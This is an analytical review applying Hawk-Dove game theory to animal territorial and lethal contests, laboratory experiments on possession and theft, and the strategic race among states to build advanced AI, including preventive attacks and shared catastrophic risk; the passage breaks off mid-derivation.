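Floaters attack less often if fights are deadlier, if owners die more often, or if floaters visit more territories. Fights can still be common when floaters rarely attack. In the example where floaters attack on one visit in ten, they visit so many territories that owners are attacked about as often as they die naturally. Owners lose half of these fights, so a third of all changes of ownership happen by force. This fits Grafen's view that territories change hands through real fights, although the floater leaves without fighting on nine visits out of ten.

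The paradoxical outcome requires that owners die often, floaters die rarely, and floaters find territories quickly. Under these conditions, an owner that gives up its territory loses little, because it will soon displace another owner.

Kokko and colleagues asked which outcome a population would reach if it started with everyone fighting. They drew 1,000 random sets of rates, with m, k and d between 0 and 1 and r between 0 and 10. Respect for ownership did not evolve in 398 cases, evolved fully or partially in 592, and took the paradoxical form in 10. In those ten, owners died on average 44 times as fast as floaters, which they consider extremely unlikely in nature.

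These figures are better evidence for why the paradoxical rule is rare than for how common respect is. Nobody knows how often real species have the rates that the draws produced. Drawing m evenly between 0 and 1 also favours respect, because in half of the cases an unchallenged owner leaves fewer than two offspring. Of Grafen's three conditions, only the rarity of vacancies varies in the model. The other two always hold, since owners keep their territories until they die or lose them and only owners breed.

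### Why desperation does not favour intruders

Some biologists expected intruders to be more aggressive than owners because of the desperado effect. Kokko and colleagues reply that desperation makes having a territory more important, just as much for an owner who might lose one as for a floater who might gain one. When a determined floater attacks, both animals choose between the same risky fight and life as a floater. In the model, when everyone fights, owners should keep fighting under the same condition as floaters.

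Grafen had already written that the same conditions for fighting apply to owners and intruders, and that neither should fight where vacancies are common. The reply shows that desperation alone cannot explain why owners win, but it does not refute his claim that desperate intruders attack.

In the model of Kokko and colleagues, a floater's best choice can reverse as fighting spreads, because the deaths of other floaters make waiting safer. Those deaths give an owner more reason to fight, since fewer floaters remain to challenge it and its territory becomes more valuable. An owner also gains by standing firm when a floater is unwilling to fight, because the model gives each animal an even chance of the territory if neither fights. Owners therefore always fight in all three of the ordinary outcomes, while floaters may not.

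They then added differences in strength. Each animal was born strong or weak with equal probability, and the strong always beat the weak. In one example, floaters attacked in about 40% of encounters when all animals were equally strong and in about 23% when they were not. Strong animals had accumulated as owners, making up 94% of owners but 48% of floaters. In another example, adding these differences turned a population without respect for ownership into one where floaters attacked 78% of the time.

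### Contests linked by injury and scarcity

Mesterton-Gibbons had already linked contests together in a 1992 model, and his results were closer to Grafen's. In the model, animals need a site to reproduce and meet a series of randomly chosen opponents. The result of one contest determines whether an animal is an owner or an intruder in the next. Unlike two fixed rivals in a repeated game, these animals cannot punish an opponent later, because they will not meet it again. The future matters only because an animal that gives way uninjured may find another site.

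*The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt, 2014) describes a version of this game. Each animal is either an owner or a non-owner, and either injured or uninjured. Injuries are permanent, and even the winner of a fight may be injured. An injured non-owner can no longer search for a site, and an injured owner gives up its site if attacked. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability. When it ends, an uninjured owner gets the full payoff, an injured owner gets less, and a non-owner gets nothing.

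In the 1992 model, always fighting is the only ESS for some combinations of site scarcity, fitness lost in a fight and the probability of another round. It is more likely to be an ESS when sites are scarce, when fights reduce fitness only a little, and when the game is likely to end soon, for example because predators are common. Scarce sites and a short game reduce what an animal can expect to gain by giving way. For other combinations, either Bourgeois or anti-Bourgeois is the only ESS, or two or all three of these strategies are stable. Always giving way is never stable.

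If owners had little or no advantage in fights, the peaceful population followed the anti-Bourgeois rule. Bourgeois became the peaceful ESS only when owners were sufficiently likely to win, and owners needed a larger advantage when sites were scarcer. Mesterton-Gibbons took this as support for Grafen's claim that ownership cannot settle disputes when animals need a scarce long-term territory to breed, even if owners are stronger.

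Kokko and colleagues object that he assumed owners are more likely to win. He also fixed the scarcity of sites in advance, whereas in their model the number of floaters results from how much the animals fight. The 2014 version instead assumes that an intruder sometimes believes it is the owner, for instance because the real owner was briefly away. With such mistakes, Bourgeois can evolve even if owners are no more likely to win than intruders. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues add that confusion about ownership does not fully explain why the anti-Bourgeois rule is so rare.

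### What later models add

Partial respect also appears in *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* (Argasinski and Rudnicki, 2019), which models births, deaths and changes of role over time. Intruders inspect nest sites one at a time, settle in vacant ones and meet the owners of occupied ones. Each animal inherits its strategy. For some rates, Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois are both stable, and whichever has more than half the population takes over. If some Hawks or Doves are also present, Bourgeois can take over from less than half.

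For other rates Bourgeois is not stable, and the population settles into a mixture of Bourgeois players and a small number of Hawks. In their example there are 10,000 nest sites and each animal in a fight has a 40% chance of surviving. Owners breed 80 times as fast as they die of natural causes, so a site is extremely valuable. Most of the population still gives way to owners because fights are so deadly. This supports Kokko and colleagues' view that partial respect for ownership is possible when the prize is important, but it is a simulation with chosen values and does not show how common that outcome is. Argasinski and Rudnicki expect the rules to differ between goods, so animals that respect ownership of nest sites might still steal food.

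In these models, how owners respond to a growing number of floaters depends on whether an intruder has to take the whole territory. In *Facing the crowd* (2013), floaters join an owner as subordinates and never try to evict it, and owners put less effort into defence as the number of floaters grows. In the model of Kokko and colleagues, where floaters want the whole territory, owners keep fighting however many floaters there are.

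Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, studied owners of goods that can be shared, such as a carcass. A thief takes less when the owner resists. If thieves know nothing about individual owners, defence evolves only when the amount it saves exceeds what the owner loses by fighting. If thieves can tell which owners are aggressive, they learn to avoid those owners, so aggression also deters later thefts. Aggressive owners and cautious thieves then evolve together, and defence can persist even when it saves nothing from the theft in progress. Hinsch and Komdeur exclude the defence of entire territories from this result, so it does not answer Grafen's argument about animals that must take a territory or never breed.

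Kokko and colleagues agree with Grafen that everyone will fight when vacancies are rare and losing is not very dangerous, but they disagree with him about how often long-term territories meet those conditions. Grafen expected serious fighting over such territories as a rule. Kokko and colleagues expect at least partial respect in many species, because deadly fights thin out the competitors. To settle this, biologists would have to measure how fast floaters die, how often they find vacancies and how many losers die. Kokko and colleagues say that such detailed population data are seldom available.

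Researchers also disagree about why owners win. Leimar and McNamara, reviewing fifty years of research, think the main reason is probably that owners are stronger or value the resource more, which is closer to Grafen's view. Kokko and colleagues reply that a convention could still exist alongside such differences. Counting who wins cannot settle the question, because even where every intruder is willing to fight, owners may win more often because strong animals have already become owners. They propose recording how often intruders start fights, and comparing rivals of equal strength to see whether owners still have an advantage.

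## What animals and people do when the stakes are high

Fights to the death are rare among animals. Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, used game theory to model a fight in which each side gradually learns which of them is stronger, and which ends when one gives up or dies. A losing contestant gains by giving up only if it has good prospects elsewhere. The model therefore predicts that deadly fighting should evolve when the prize is worth about as much as, or more than, what a contestant could expect to gain by surviving without it.

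Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, give the condition as a formula that also covers relatives. Fatal fighting can evolve when:

value of the future / value of the prize < 1 − r

Here r is the relatedness of the two rivals, which is 0 for strangers and ½ for full brothers. Strangers should fight to the death if the prize is worth more than their future, but brothers should do so only if it is worth more than twice their future, because a brother who wins passes on some of the loser's genes. When fights between strangers always kill the loser, the condition gives the threshold V = C again, because C is then the future the loser gives up.

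### Rivals in a closed space

Honeybee queens are the extreme case. At most one newly emerged queen can inherit the colony, and a queen that loses it can expect almost no offspring. Because the value of the future is then near zero, the formula predicts a fight between any rivals that are not genetically identical. Leimar and McNamara report that the queens fight to the death, although they are probably related.

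Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig fight over the females there. Leimar and McNamara cite a comparison across species in which males had more severe injuries in species where fewer females emerged per fig. This is expected, because males compete more fiercely for each mating when there are fewer females. The species may also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The weapons of these animals fit the same pattern. The stings of honeybee queens and the mandibles of male fig wasps evolved to damage or kill, whereas in many groups horns and tusks began as small, dangerous weapons and became large ones that rivals use mainly for display and pushing.

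*Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* (Zenner, O'Callaghan and Griffin, 2014) was the first report of deadly fighting in roundworms (nematodes), though biologists already knew of it in fig wasps, spiders and ants. The species it describes, *Steinernema longicaudum*, kills insects and breeds inside their bodies. A male coils around another male and presses his copulatory spines against him, often until the victim is paralysed or dead.

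Some males enter a fresh insect as juveniles and meet few rivals, who may be unrelated to them. Other males are born in the insect in later generations and grow up among many rivals, including their own brothers. Zenner and colleagues raised both kinds in drops of insect blood, paired males of the same kind, and checked them after 24 hours.

| Result after 24 hours | Males that had entered from outside (83 pairs) | Males of the later-generation kind (96 pairs) |
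|---|---|---|
| At least one male dead | 58% | 13% |
| At least one male dead or paralysed | 73% | 16% |

No more than 3% of males kept alone died. Females kept in pairs rarely died either, so sharing a drop does not by itself explain the deaths. Losing a fight was also nearly as bad as dying for a male's chances of reproducing. After 54 other fights, 53 of the winners later fertilised a female, but only 8 of the losers did.

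Neither kind of male can easily leave to breed elsewhere, so both have poor prospects outside the contest. But they gain different amounts by killing a rival. If males share the matings equally, killing his only rival raises a male's share from a half to the whole. In a group of fifty, killing one rival raises his share only from 1/50 to 1/49, and the victim may be his brother. Later-generation males fought less even when the experimenters gave them a single opponent, which suggests that selection has adapted each kind to the number of rivals it usually meets.

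Zenner and colleagues also dissected 72 infected wax moth larvae and found that 12% of the males and 3% of the females inside them were dead. On average, more than 20% of males had died in larvae with up to 50 males, and a smaller share had died in more crowded larvae. The evidence for this difference is weaker, because the seven density classes did not differ significantly from one another. The difference became significant only when the researchers divided the larvae at 50 males, after looking at the pattern.

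### Wasps that fight over hosts and mates

Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs on other insects, which their larvae eat. Females of some species fight over these hosts, and experimenters can vary both the prize and the contestants' prospects.

Stockermans and Hardy (2013), in *Subjective and objective components of resource value additively increase aggression*, staged 79 contests between females of the wasp *Goniozus legneri*, which lives about ten days. The two wasps in each contest were close in weight and age, and each already had a host, a moth larva, so neither was the intruder. The hosts weighed about 29 milligrams in some contests and 53 in others. Some pairs were one or two days old and others five to seven.

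Wasps were more aggressive when they were older and when the host was larger. Age explained 43% of the variation in aggression and host size only 9%. Stockermans and Hardy think that older females value a host more because they have less hope of finding another. On Grafen's definitions, age should affect aggression in two ways, because poorer prospects raise V and lower C, while a larger host raises only V. The two percentages cannot prove this, because there is no way to tell whether five days of age is a bigger change than 24 milligrams of host weight. The experiment measured the share of encounters that involved chasing, biting, stinging or grappling, not how many wasps died.

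*Effect of variation in objective resource value on extreme male combat* (Liu and Hao, 2019) compares fights over a valuable prize with fights over a worthless one. Females of the wasp *Anastatus disparis* mate only once, so a mated female is worthless to other males. The researchers put four males in an arena for three hours with either a virgin or a mated female. With a virgin, 70% of the males were injured and 35% were severely injured, usually by losing two or more legs. With a mated female, 18% were severely injured.

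The males therefore responded only partly to the value of the prize. They fought harder over a worthless female than with no female present, and when Liu and Hao hid the female, the males fought just as hard whether or not she had mated. Liu and Hao suggest that males discover a female's status only after she has rejected them several times, so until then they may be fighting over a female who will not mate with them. Selection can act only on the cues that animals perceive, so a contest may be deadly because a prize looks valuable, even if it is not.

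In *The evolutionarily stable strategy, animal contests, parasitoids, pest control and sociality*, Hardy and Mesterton-Gibbons (2023) reviewed contests between female parasitoids and found that they largely match the theory. Females of some species bite or sting each other, occasionally to death. Fights between *Eupelmus vuilleti* females are mild, with kicking and pushing, and the loser has a good alternative. These wasps drill to lay eggs on weevil larvae, which are fairly common. Drilling takes more energy than fighting, but a wasp seems to do better by waiting to reuse a hole that another wasp has drilled than by fighting for it.

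### Queens that give way and die

Cronin and Monnin wrote about an ant, *Aphaenogaster senilis*, that seems to break the rule. A colony has about 1,300 workers and one queen. If she dies, the workers raise a few replacements, full sisters born about two weeks apart, and only one can survive. The first-born usually inherits the colony. The younger queens do not fight, and the workers eventually kill them. In one experiment, second-born queens held back even when the first-born had lost a mandible and could not bite properly.

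A younger queen has almost no chance of breeding elsewhere, so the formula predicts that she will fight. Cronin and Monnin point out that the usual models assume one survivor. If both queens die, the colony may die too. Full sisters in these ants have a relatedness of ¾, so a queen that yields still gains a good deal through her sister's offspring. If the two are evenly matched, the younger does better by yielding when the chance that a fight kills both exceeds:

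(1 − r)/(1 + r)

This is one in seven for full sisters and 1 for strangers, so a queen facing a stranger should always fight. In several other ant species, unrelated queens start a nest together and later fight over it.

Birth order works here as a convention, although the younger queens have nothing to gain elsewhere. Two factors missing from the Hawk-Dove game support it. The loser has a genetic stake in the winner, and the workers kill whichever queen loses. This explanation is incomplete, because the model also implies that a much stronger younger queen should fight, and the queens facing a disabled sister did not. Cronin and Monnin suggest that sisters are normally too alike for selection to have favoured assessing each other's strength. They also allow that the workers may control the younger queen's behaviour, for example by how much they feed her as a larva.

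### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

Grafen's example of a contest over something of little value was the speckled wood butterfly, whose males hold short-lived patches of sunlight. In 1978 the biologist N. B. Davies published a field test of the ownership convention on these males. He netted an owner, waited until another male had moved into the patch, and released the first. The new owner won every time, after a brief encounter. The males seemed to be following the convention, since the same male could win as an owner and lose as an intruder.

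Later work, summarised by Leimar and McNamara, did not support this. When an owner left his patch of his own accord and another male moved in, the earlier owner typically won it back after a contest in the air. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer and were more likely to win. This suggests that how a male fights depends on what he expects the patch to yield rather than on who arrived first.

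The dispute is about why residents win and does not affect the prediction about deadly fighting. On either account, when males can soon find another patch of sunlight, one of them gives up. But the butterflies are no longer clear evidence that animals respect ownership for its own sake when the stakes are low.

### What the animal studies leave unmeasured

Most of these studies count injuries, deaths or aggressive acts instead of offspring, and infer from the animals' way of life whether the prize is large compared with their future prospects. This is enough to show that fighting becomes more dangerous as those prospects fall, but not to find the point where V = C. Hardy and Mesterton-Gibbons note that a model can be tested even when its parameters are unobserved, by comparing how often it predicts an outcome with how often that outcome occurs. This test is only as reliable as the guess about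 which parameter values are plausible.

Male bowl and doily spiders fight over females' webs, which are valuable because they are hard to find. Researchers fitted a model like Enquist and Leimar's to these contests, including whether each ended in a lethal injury or in one male giving up. Leimar and McNamara consider the fit a success.

A second gap is that these studies test whether high stakes produce dangerous fights, but not whether an ownership rule collapses as the stakes rise. Honeybee queens, male fig wasps and the paired nematodes do not face an owner when they fight, and Stockermans and Hardy deliberately gave both wasps a host.

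In studies that do have owners, it is hard to tell whether they win because of the convention or because of their other advantages. The first wasp to reach a host may already have examined it, subdued it and matured eggs for it. If she then drives off a latecomer, the ownership convention and her greater stake in the host could explain her victory equally well.

### Possession in the laboratory

With people, an experimenter can set V and C in money and make the rivals equally strong. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti did this in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (2020) because animals follow the ownership rule far more often than its reverse, though the basic game favours neither. They cite a survey by Kokko and colleagues of 100 papers, in which 84 species followed the ownership rule and only one followed the reverse.

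In an experiment in Rome, 474 people, most of them students, played in groups of six. In each of 30 rounds, group members met in random pairs and chose between Hawk and Dove, which the instructions called A and B. The prize was 50 tokens, worth one euro, and losing a fight cost 100 tokens. Two Hawks lost 25 tokens each on average. A Hawk facing a Dove got 50 and the Dove got nothing. Two Doves got 15 each, since sharing also carried a small cost.

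Before each choice, one of five procedures distinguished the two players. In three, one player received the 50 tokens in advance, either by chance, by winning a one-minute task of moving sliders on a screen, or by being first to find a hidden code. In the other two, nobody held the tokens and the players were only labelled red and blue, either by chance or according to who found the code first. The rates below are approximate and come from Fabbri and colleagues' regression coefficients.

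| How the roles arose | Possessor fights | Intruder gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens won in the slider task | 73% | 68% |
| Tokens won by finding the code | 67% | 58% |
| Tokens given by chance | 57% | 64% |
| Colour won by finding the code | 61% | 69% |
| Colour given by chance | 54% | 48% |

(For the random colours, Fabbri and colleagues counted as "possessor" whichever colour a group had tended to favour in its first ten rounds.)

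Possession led people towards the ownership rule and never towards its opposite. Random colours produced hardly any coordination, although in theory they work just as well. People were also more willing to defend tokens they had earned, which should make no difference in the Hawk-Dove game.

Even so, roughly a third of intruders attacked in the slider treatment, where the prize was worth only half the cost and most possessors fought back. On average, an intruder lost about 5 tokens by attacking and gained about 4 by giving way. When chance assigned the tokens, possessors defended them less often, and attacking paid about as well as leaving. Most intruders still left, so something other than the payoffs was holding them back. One possible reason, which Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge, is that their students had learned to respect possession long before the experiment, although studies of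 young children also point to an innate disposition.

Hartley (2019), in *The continuing evolution of ownership*, warns against treating "first come, first served" as the natural human rule, because people seldom keep what they are first to obtain. Among the Netsilik of the Arctic, twelve of the fourteen portions cut from a seal go to partners outside the hunter's close relations. In Hartley's model, more harmful fights can even undermine first possession, because the owner is harmed too and may gain more by giving meat away than by defending it. The Hawk-Dove game gives the opposite result because nobody in that game benefits from handing over a prize.

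### Changing the cost of a fight

Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?*, varied the ratio of V to C. Each of 1,120 adults in Britain played one Hawk-Dove game online against a stranger, with no owner or intruder. The prize (V) was always 120 points, worth 60 pence, and the cost of a fight (C) took one of seven values from 136 to 440 points, so V ranged from 88% of C down to 27%. Some people had ten seconds to choose, others had to wait at least a minute, others had to spend that minute writing down their reasons, and the rest chose at their own pace.

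In theory, the share of Hawks equals V/C, so it should have fallen from 88% to 27% as fights became more costly. Among people who chose at their own pace, 31% played Hawk overall, and the statistical estimates imply a drop only from about 35% to 27%, which was not significant by the usual standard. Near the threshold where V equals C, people were far more peaceful than the theory predicts.

Caution does not fully explain this. On average, participants guessed that a little under half of the others would play Hawk. If they were right, attacking was the better choice wherever the cost of a fight was low. Yet only about 30% of those who had no enforced delay chose the action that paid best given their own guess. Among those who had to wait, 36% did, and the cost of a fight did affect their choices. The stakes may also have been too small to make participants think carefully.

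Time pressure pushed behaviour the other way. Hawk choices rose to 40% with a ten-second limit, and fell to 24% with an enforced wait and 22% when people gave written reasons. The rise is less certain because it came mainly from people who overran the ten seconds, though Bilancini and colleagues reply that those people may have felt the pressure most.

Every cost in the experiment was higher than the prize, so it gives no direct evidence of behaviour when the prize exceeds the cost of fighting (V > C). The prisoner's dilemma experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled are better evidence for that case.

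### Stealing without a penalty

In the experiments in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2010), people could specialise in making different goods and exchange them, but anyone could also take another person's goods at no cost. In Hawk-Dove terms, C is zero, so any prize is past the threshold.

Participants did sometimes take from each other freely. In Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010), an account of a public demonstration of a related experiment, one of its designers, Bart Wilson, describes people laughing in amazement at how precarious respect for property is. Players at the demonstration argued in a chat room, with their messages shown on a screen, and teased and scolded one another into playing fair.

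Yet in five of Kimbrough's six sessions, people arrived at a convention he called "mutual taking", which made taking reciprocal. If I may take what I need from you, you may take what you need from me, and the two thefts amount to a trade. Exchange then crowded out ordinary theft. Kimbrough had first simulated the economy with software agents that reciprocated and gradually adjusted their behaviour towards higher earnings. The simulation failed to predict what people did because the agents did not have the option of mutual taking, which people invented. Once he gave the agents that option, they adopted it and their results matched those of the human sessions.

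Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, examined what distinguishes successful groups from others. In successful groups, people organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit if theft stopped, and showed by their actions that they meant it. Outcomes were worse on average when the experimenters let people buy or use private protection for their goods.

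These results do not contradict the calculation for a single encounter, but they limit what we can conclude from it. The repeated Hawk-Dove game cannot explain them either, because the threat of future fights deters nobody when fights do no harm. Something else must have made theft a bad strategy, most likely the loss of trade. People in these sessions kept producing goods for each other, and a person who only steals soon has neighbours who stop producing things worth stealing or stop letting him take what he needs.

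Fabbri and colleagues mention experiments in which one person may take another's money and the victim cannot respond. Many people still take less than they could, so some respect for property evidently does not depend on C.

Both kinds of restraint have limits when the prize is larger. Nobody in the trading sessions could seize everything at once and permanently shut the others out. A thief who could would no longer need to trade, and the other players would have nothing left to withhold.

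## The case that a decisive AI advantage is worth fighting for

Some writers on advanced AI expect that the first state or company to build it could take everything for good, which no thief in the trading experiments could do. If they are right, the contest for AI is more like a fight between honeybee queens than one between butterflies over a patch of sunlight.

### What a decisive strategic advantage is

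In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, Nick Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage (DSA) for a lead big enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a DSA as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power, and adds that the holder must be able to sustain that position indefinitely.

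A very large AI lead can still fall short of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals but leave their nuclear deterrents intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also remove those deterrents and leave the rivals at the winner's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a DSA. It might require AI that could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that let nothing through.

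*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why some people expect a small lead to grow so large. They expect that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's and the gap will keep widening. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has written that a democratic coalition might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Patell and Guest think it unclear whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all, but a state that fears one may act on that fear.

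### Two contests

The contest for AI is two contests, though people often talk about it as one. One is a race to build and deploy the technology first. In the other, a state that is behind decides whether to attack the leader's project before it is finished. The Hawk-Dove game fits the two differently.

| | Racing to deploy first | Attacking the leader's project |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the prize | Nobody | The leader has a project, but not yet the advantage |
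| Hawk | Race, cutting safety work if necessary | Sabotage or strike the project |
| Dove | Hold back | Let the project finish |
| V, the prize | Lasting dominance | What the attacker gains beyond stopping the project, such as the lead |
| L, the cost of giving way | Living under the rival's dominance | The same |
| C, the cost of losing | Mostly the same L | Retaliation, plus L |

An ownership convention cannot apply to the AI race, because nobody owns the prize yet. The rivals could follow another rule, such as letting the leader win, but that rule would be what Grafen called divisive, because the same state would lose every time.

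In the second contest, the leader owns the project, and under the convention the laggard would leave it alone. But the project is only a means to the prize. A laggard that respects the leader's ownership today lets the leader finish something that could end all later contests.

### Why a laggard might attack

A state that lets a rival acquire a decisive strategic advantage can expect only what the winner chooses to allow, so the future is worth close to nothing to it. It also could not punish the winner later, and the winner would enjoy the prize every year from then on. Respect for ownership fails most easily under these conditions.

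Let c be the harm that a failed attack brings on top of L, and p the chance that an attack stops the project. Attacking is then the better choice when:

p(V + L) > (1 − p)c

A state can be past the threshold for attacking without wanting the prize itself. Suppose the laggard wants only to stop the project, not to dominate anyone, so V is zero. With an even chance of success, it should attack whenever L is greater than c. If the leader would retaliate even after a successful attack, the laggard incurs c either way, and L must be more than twice c.

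*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this argument about the United States and China. It assumes that states seek mainly to survive, that they understand what superintelligence would mean, and that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Nuclear powers now leave each other alone because even the loser of a war could destroy some of the winner's cities. If an AI project threatened to take that ability away from rival states, they would rationally see the project as a threat to their existence.

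A full nuclear attack on the United States would be as dangerous for the attacker as letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect something smaller, such as a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, or possibly the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The attacker might judge that the war would stay limited. It would have to attack before the project was complete, because if it could still deter the owner of a finished superintelligence, the owner's advantage would not be decisive.

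They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and doubt all three:

- The rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and the main reason for racing against them disappears.
- The leader hides its progress. This is difficult when a project needs so much energy, equipment and staff.
- The rivals think they can win, and so prefer racing to attacking. The race must then be very close, which leaves no time for caution.

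Better security does not solve the problem. If spies can steal the leader's work, rivals may keep pace, which makes the lead worth less. Security that prevents the theft leaves an attack as the rivals' remaining way to stop the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that a rival has two reasons to fear the project. If the leader controls its superintelligence, it can dictate terms to everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. They think this could tempt rivals into a preventive attack to stop the leader from becoming stronger later. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an American "Manhattan Project" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the idea of such a project for superintelligence, because satellites could easily see the facility and China would not wait quietly to accept the winner's dictates.

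Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more cautious. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. But they accept that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from getting a decisive strategic advantage, and point out that Washington took that risk over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself.

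The laggard's decision depends on what it believes about L. Patell and Guest call the worst outcome "trampling," in which the winner uses its DSA to destroy another country's independence. The laggard may doubt that a DSA is possible, that the leader is about to get one, or that the leader would use it for trampling. If it gives each step an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, a loss of 10 counts as only 1.25. If an attack has even odds of success, any extra harm above 1.25 then deters it. At the same odds of success, a laggard certain of all three steps would attack unless the extra harm were above 10.

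*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash from the research organisation RAND, sets out the variables that affect this risk. According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND's researchers concluded that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect the first mover's gains to be decisive, rapid and durable. That finding fits the game, because those beliefs raise L and shorten the time left to act, but it does not show how many leaders hold them.

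### A catastrophe that strikes both sides

Many people hope that the danger of the technology itself will restrain the racers. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it will not. In his model, two states compete to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks. The model has five quantities:

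- X is the value of an AGI that works as intended. (Tan calls it V, the letter that stands for the prize in the Hawk-Dove game.)
- π is the probability that the AGI does work as intended. It rises with the time spent on safety research.
- D is what each state loses in the catastrophe that follows if it does not.
- I is what the first state pays to deploy.
- S is the share of X that goes to the state that comes second.

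The state that deploys first, the leader, expects:

(1 − S)πX − (1 − π)D − I

The other state, the follower, expects:

SπX − (1 − π)D

Both formulas contain the same catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

He then calculates two trigger values for X. Above the preemption trigger, leading is better than following:

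I/[(1 − 2S)π]

Above the survival trigger, the leader expects a net gain even after allowing for the catastrophe:

[I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]

Between the two values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region". There a state deploys because following would be worse, although it expects to lose by deploying. If the follower gets nothing, this region exists for any D above zero. If the follower gets a share, D must exceed IS/[(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]. (Tan prints a different condition in his proof, but this is the one that follows from his two triggers.)

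The next table uses invented numbers. An AGI worth 20 has an 80% chance of working, deployment costs 8, and the follower gets no share.

| D | Leader expects | Follower expects | Preemption trigger | Survival trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | −192 | −200 | 10 | 260 |

In every row, the leader is 8 better off than the follower. Increasing D tenfold leaves the preemption trigger at 10 and only widens the range of values at which states deploy at an expected loss. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not by itself slow the race. It might convince both sides that D is larger, but D does not affect the choice between leading and following.

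He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that does not strike first survives and therefore has an expected payoff of zero. The catastrophe appears only in the attacker's payoff, so the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with D.

Cancellation also depends on both states being equally likely to cause the catastrophe. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of working and its rival's only 70%, then with D = 100 it expects −12 from leading and −30 from following. A larger D now increases its incentive to race. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", and thinks it helps explain why heads of AI companies who worry about catastrophe still compete to be first. The premium can also be negative, though Tan does not discuss this. If the same state gave its rival's AGI a 90% chance of working, it would expect only −10 from following and would rather let the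 rival go first.

### Which harms count towards C

Tan's result follows from a general feature of the Hawk-Dove game. Harm from a fight deters a contestant only if giving way would avoid it. The next table starts from a prize of V = 6 and a cost of C = 2 for losing a fight, then adds a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 10. In one column the disaster happens if either side fights, and in the other only if both do.

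| Rival's move | Your move | No disaster | Disaster if anyone fights | Disaster only if both fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Hawk | 2 | −8 | −8 |
| Hawk | Dove | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Dove | Hawk | 6 | −4 | 6 |
| Dove | Dove | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without the disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and fighting is always better. If the disaster happens only when both sides fight, either side can avoid it by giving way, so its full harm counts against fighting, which has the same effect as raising C from 2 to 22. The harm from fighting then far outweighs the prize, and an ownership convention can be stable again.

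In the middle case, a contestant whose rival fights gets −8 by fighting and −10 by giving way. Fighting is better by 2, the same margin as without the disaster, which is Tan's cancellation effect. An ownership convention cannot survive because the intruder suffers the disaster whether or not it challenges the owner.

A laggard deciding whether to attack an AI project faces both kinds of harm. Nuclear retaliation counts towards C because the laggard can avoid it by leaving the project alone. Doing so would not remove the danger that the leader will lose control of its AI, so that danger counts towards L and makes an attack more attractive.

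### If the rival might hold back

The middle column also shows where Tan's argument no longer applies. If your rival plays Dove, fighting earns −4 and giving way earns 3. The disaster no longer cancels out, because you cause it by fighting.

The same is true of Tan's own payoffs. With an AGI worth 20 and D = 100, deploying first earns −12 and following earns −20, but if neither state deploys, both get 0. A state that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Tan's formulas therefore show that a larger catastrophe does not deter a state that expects its rival to deploy, but they don't show that the rival will deploy.

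Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work this out for two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first, while a country that holds back against an accelerating rival wins with a lower probability, x. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, which Abraham and colleagues write as a small c; call it K. When the rival accelerates, K cancels out, as in Tan's model. When the rival holds back, accelerating is worthwhile only if:

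(0.5 − x)(A − B) > K

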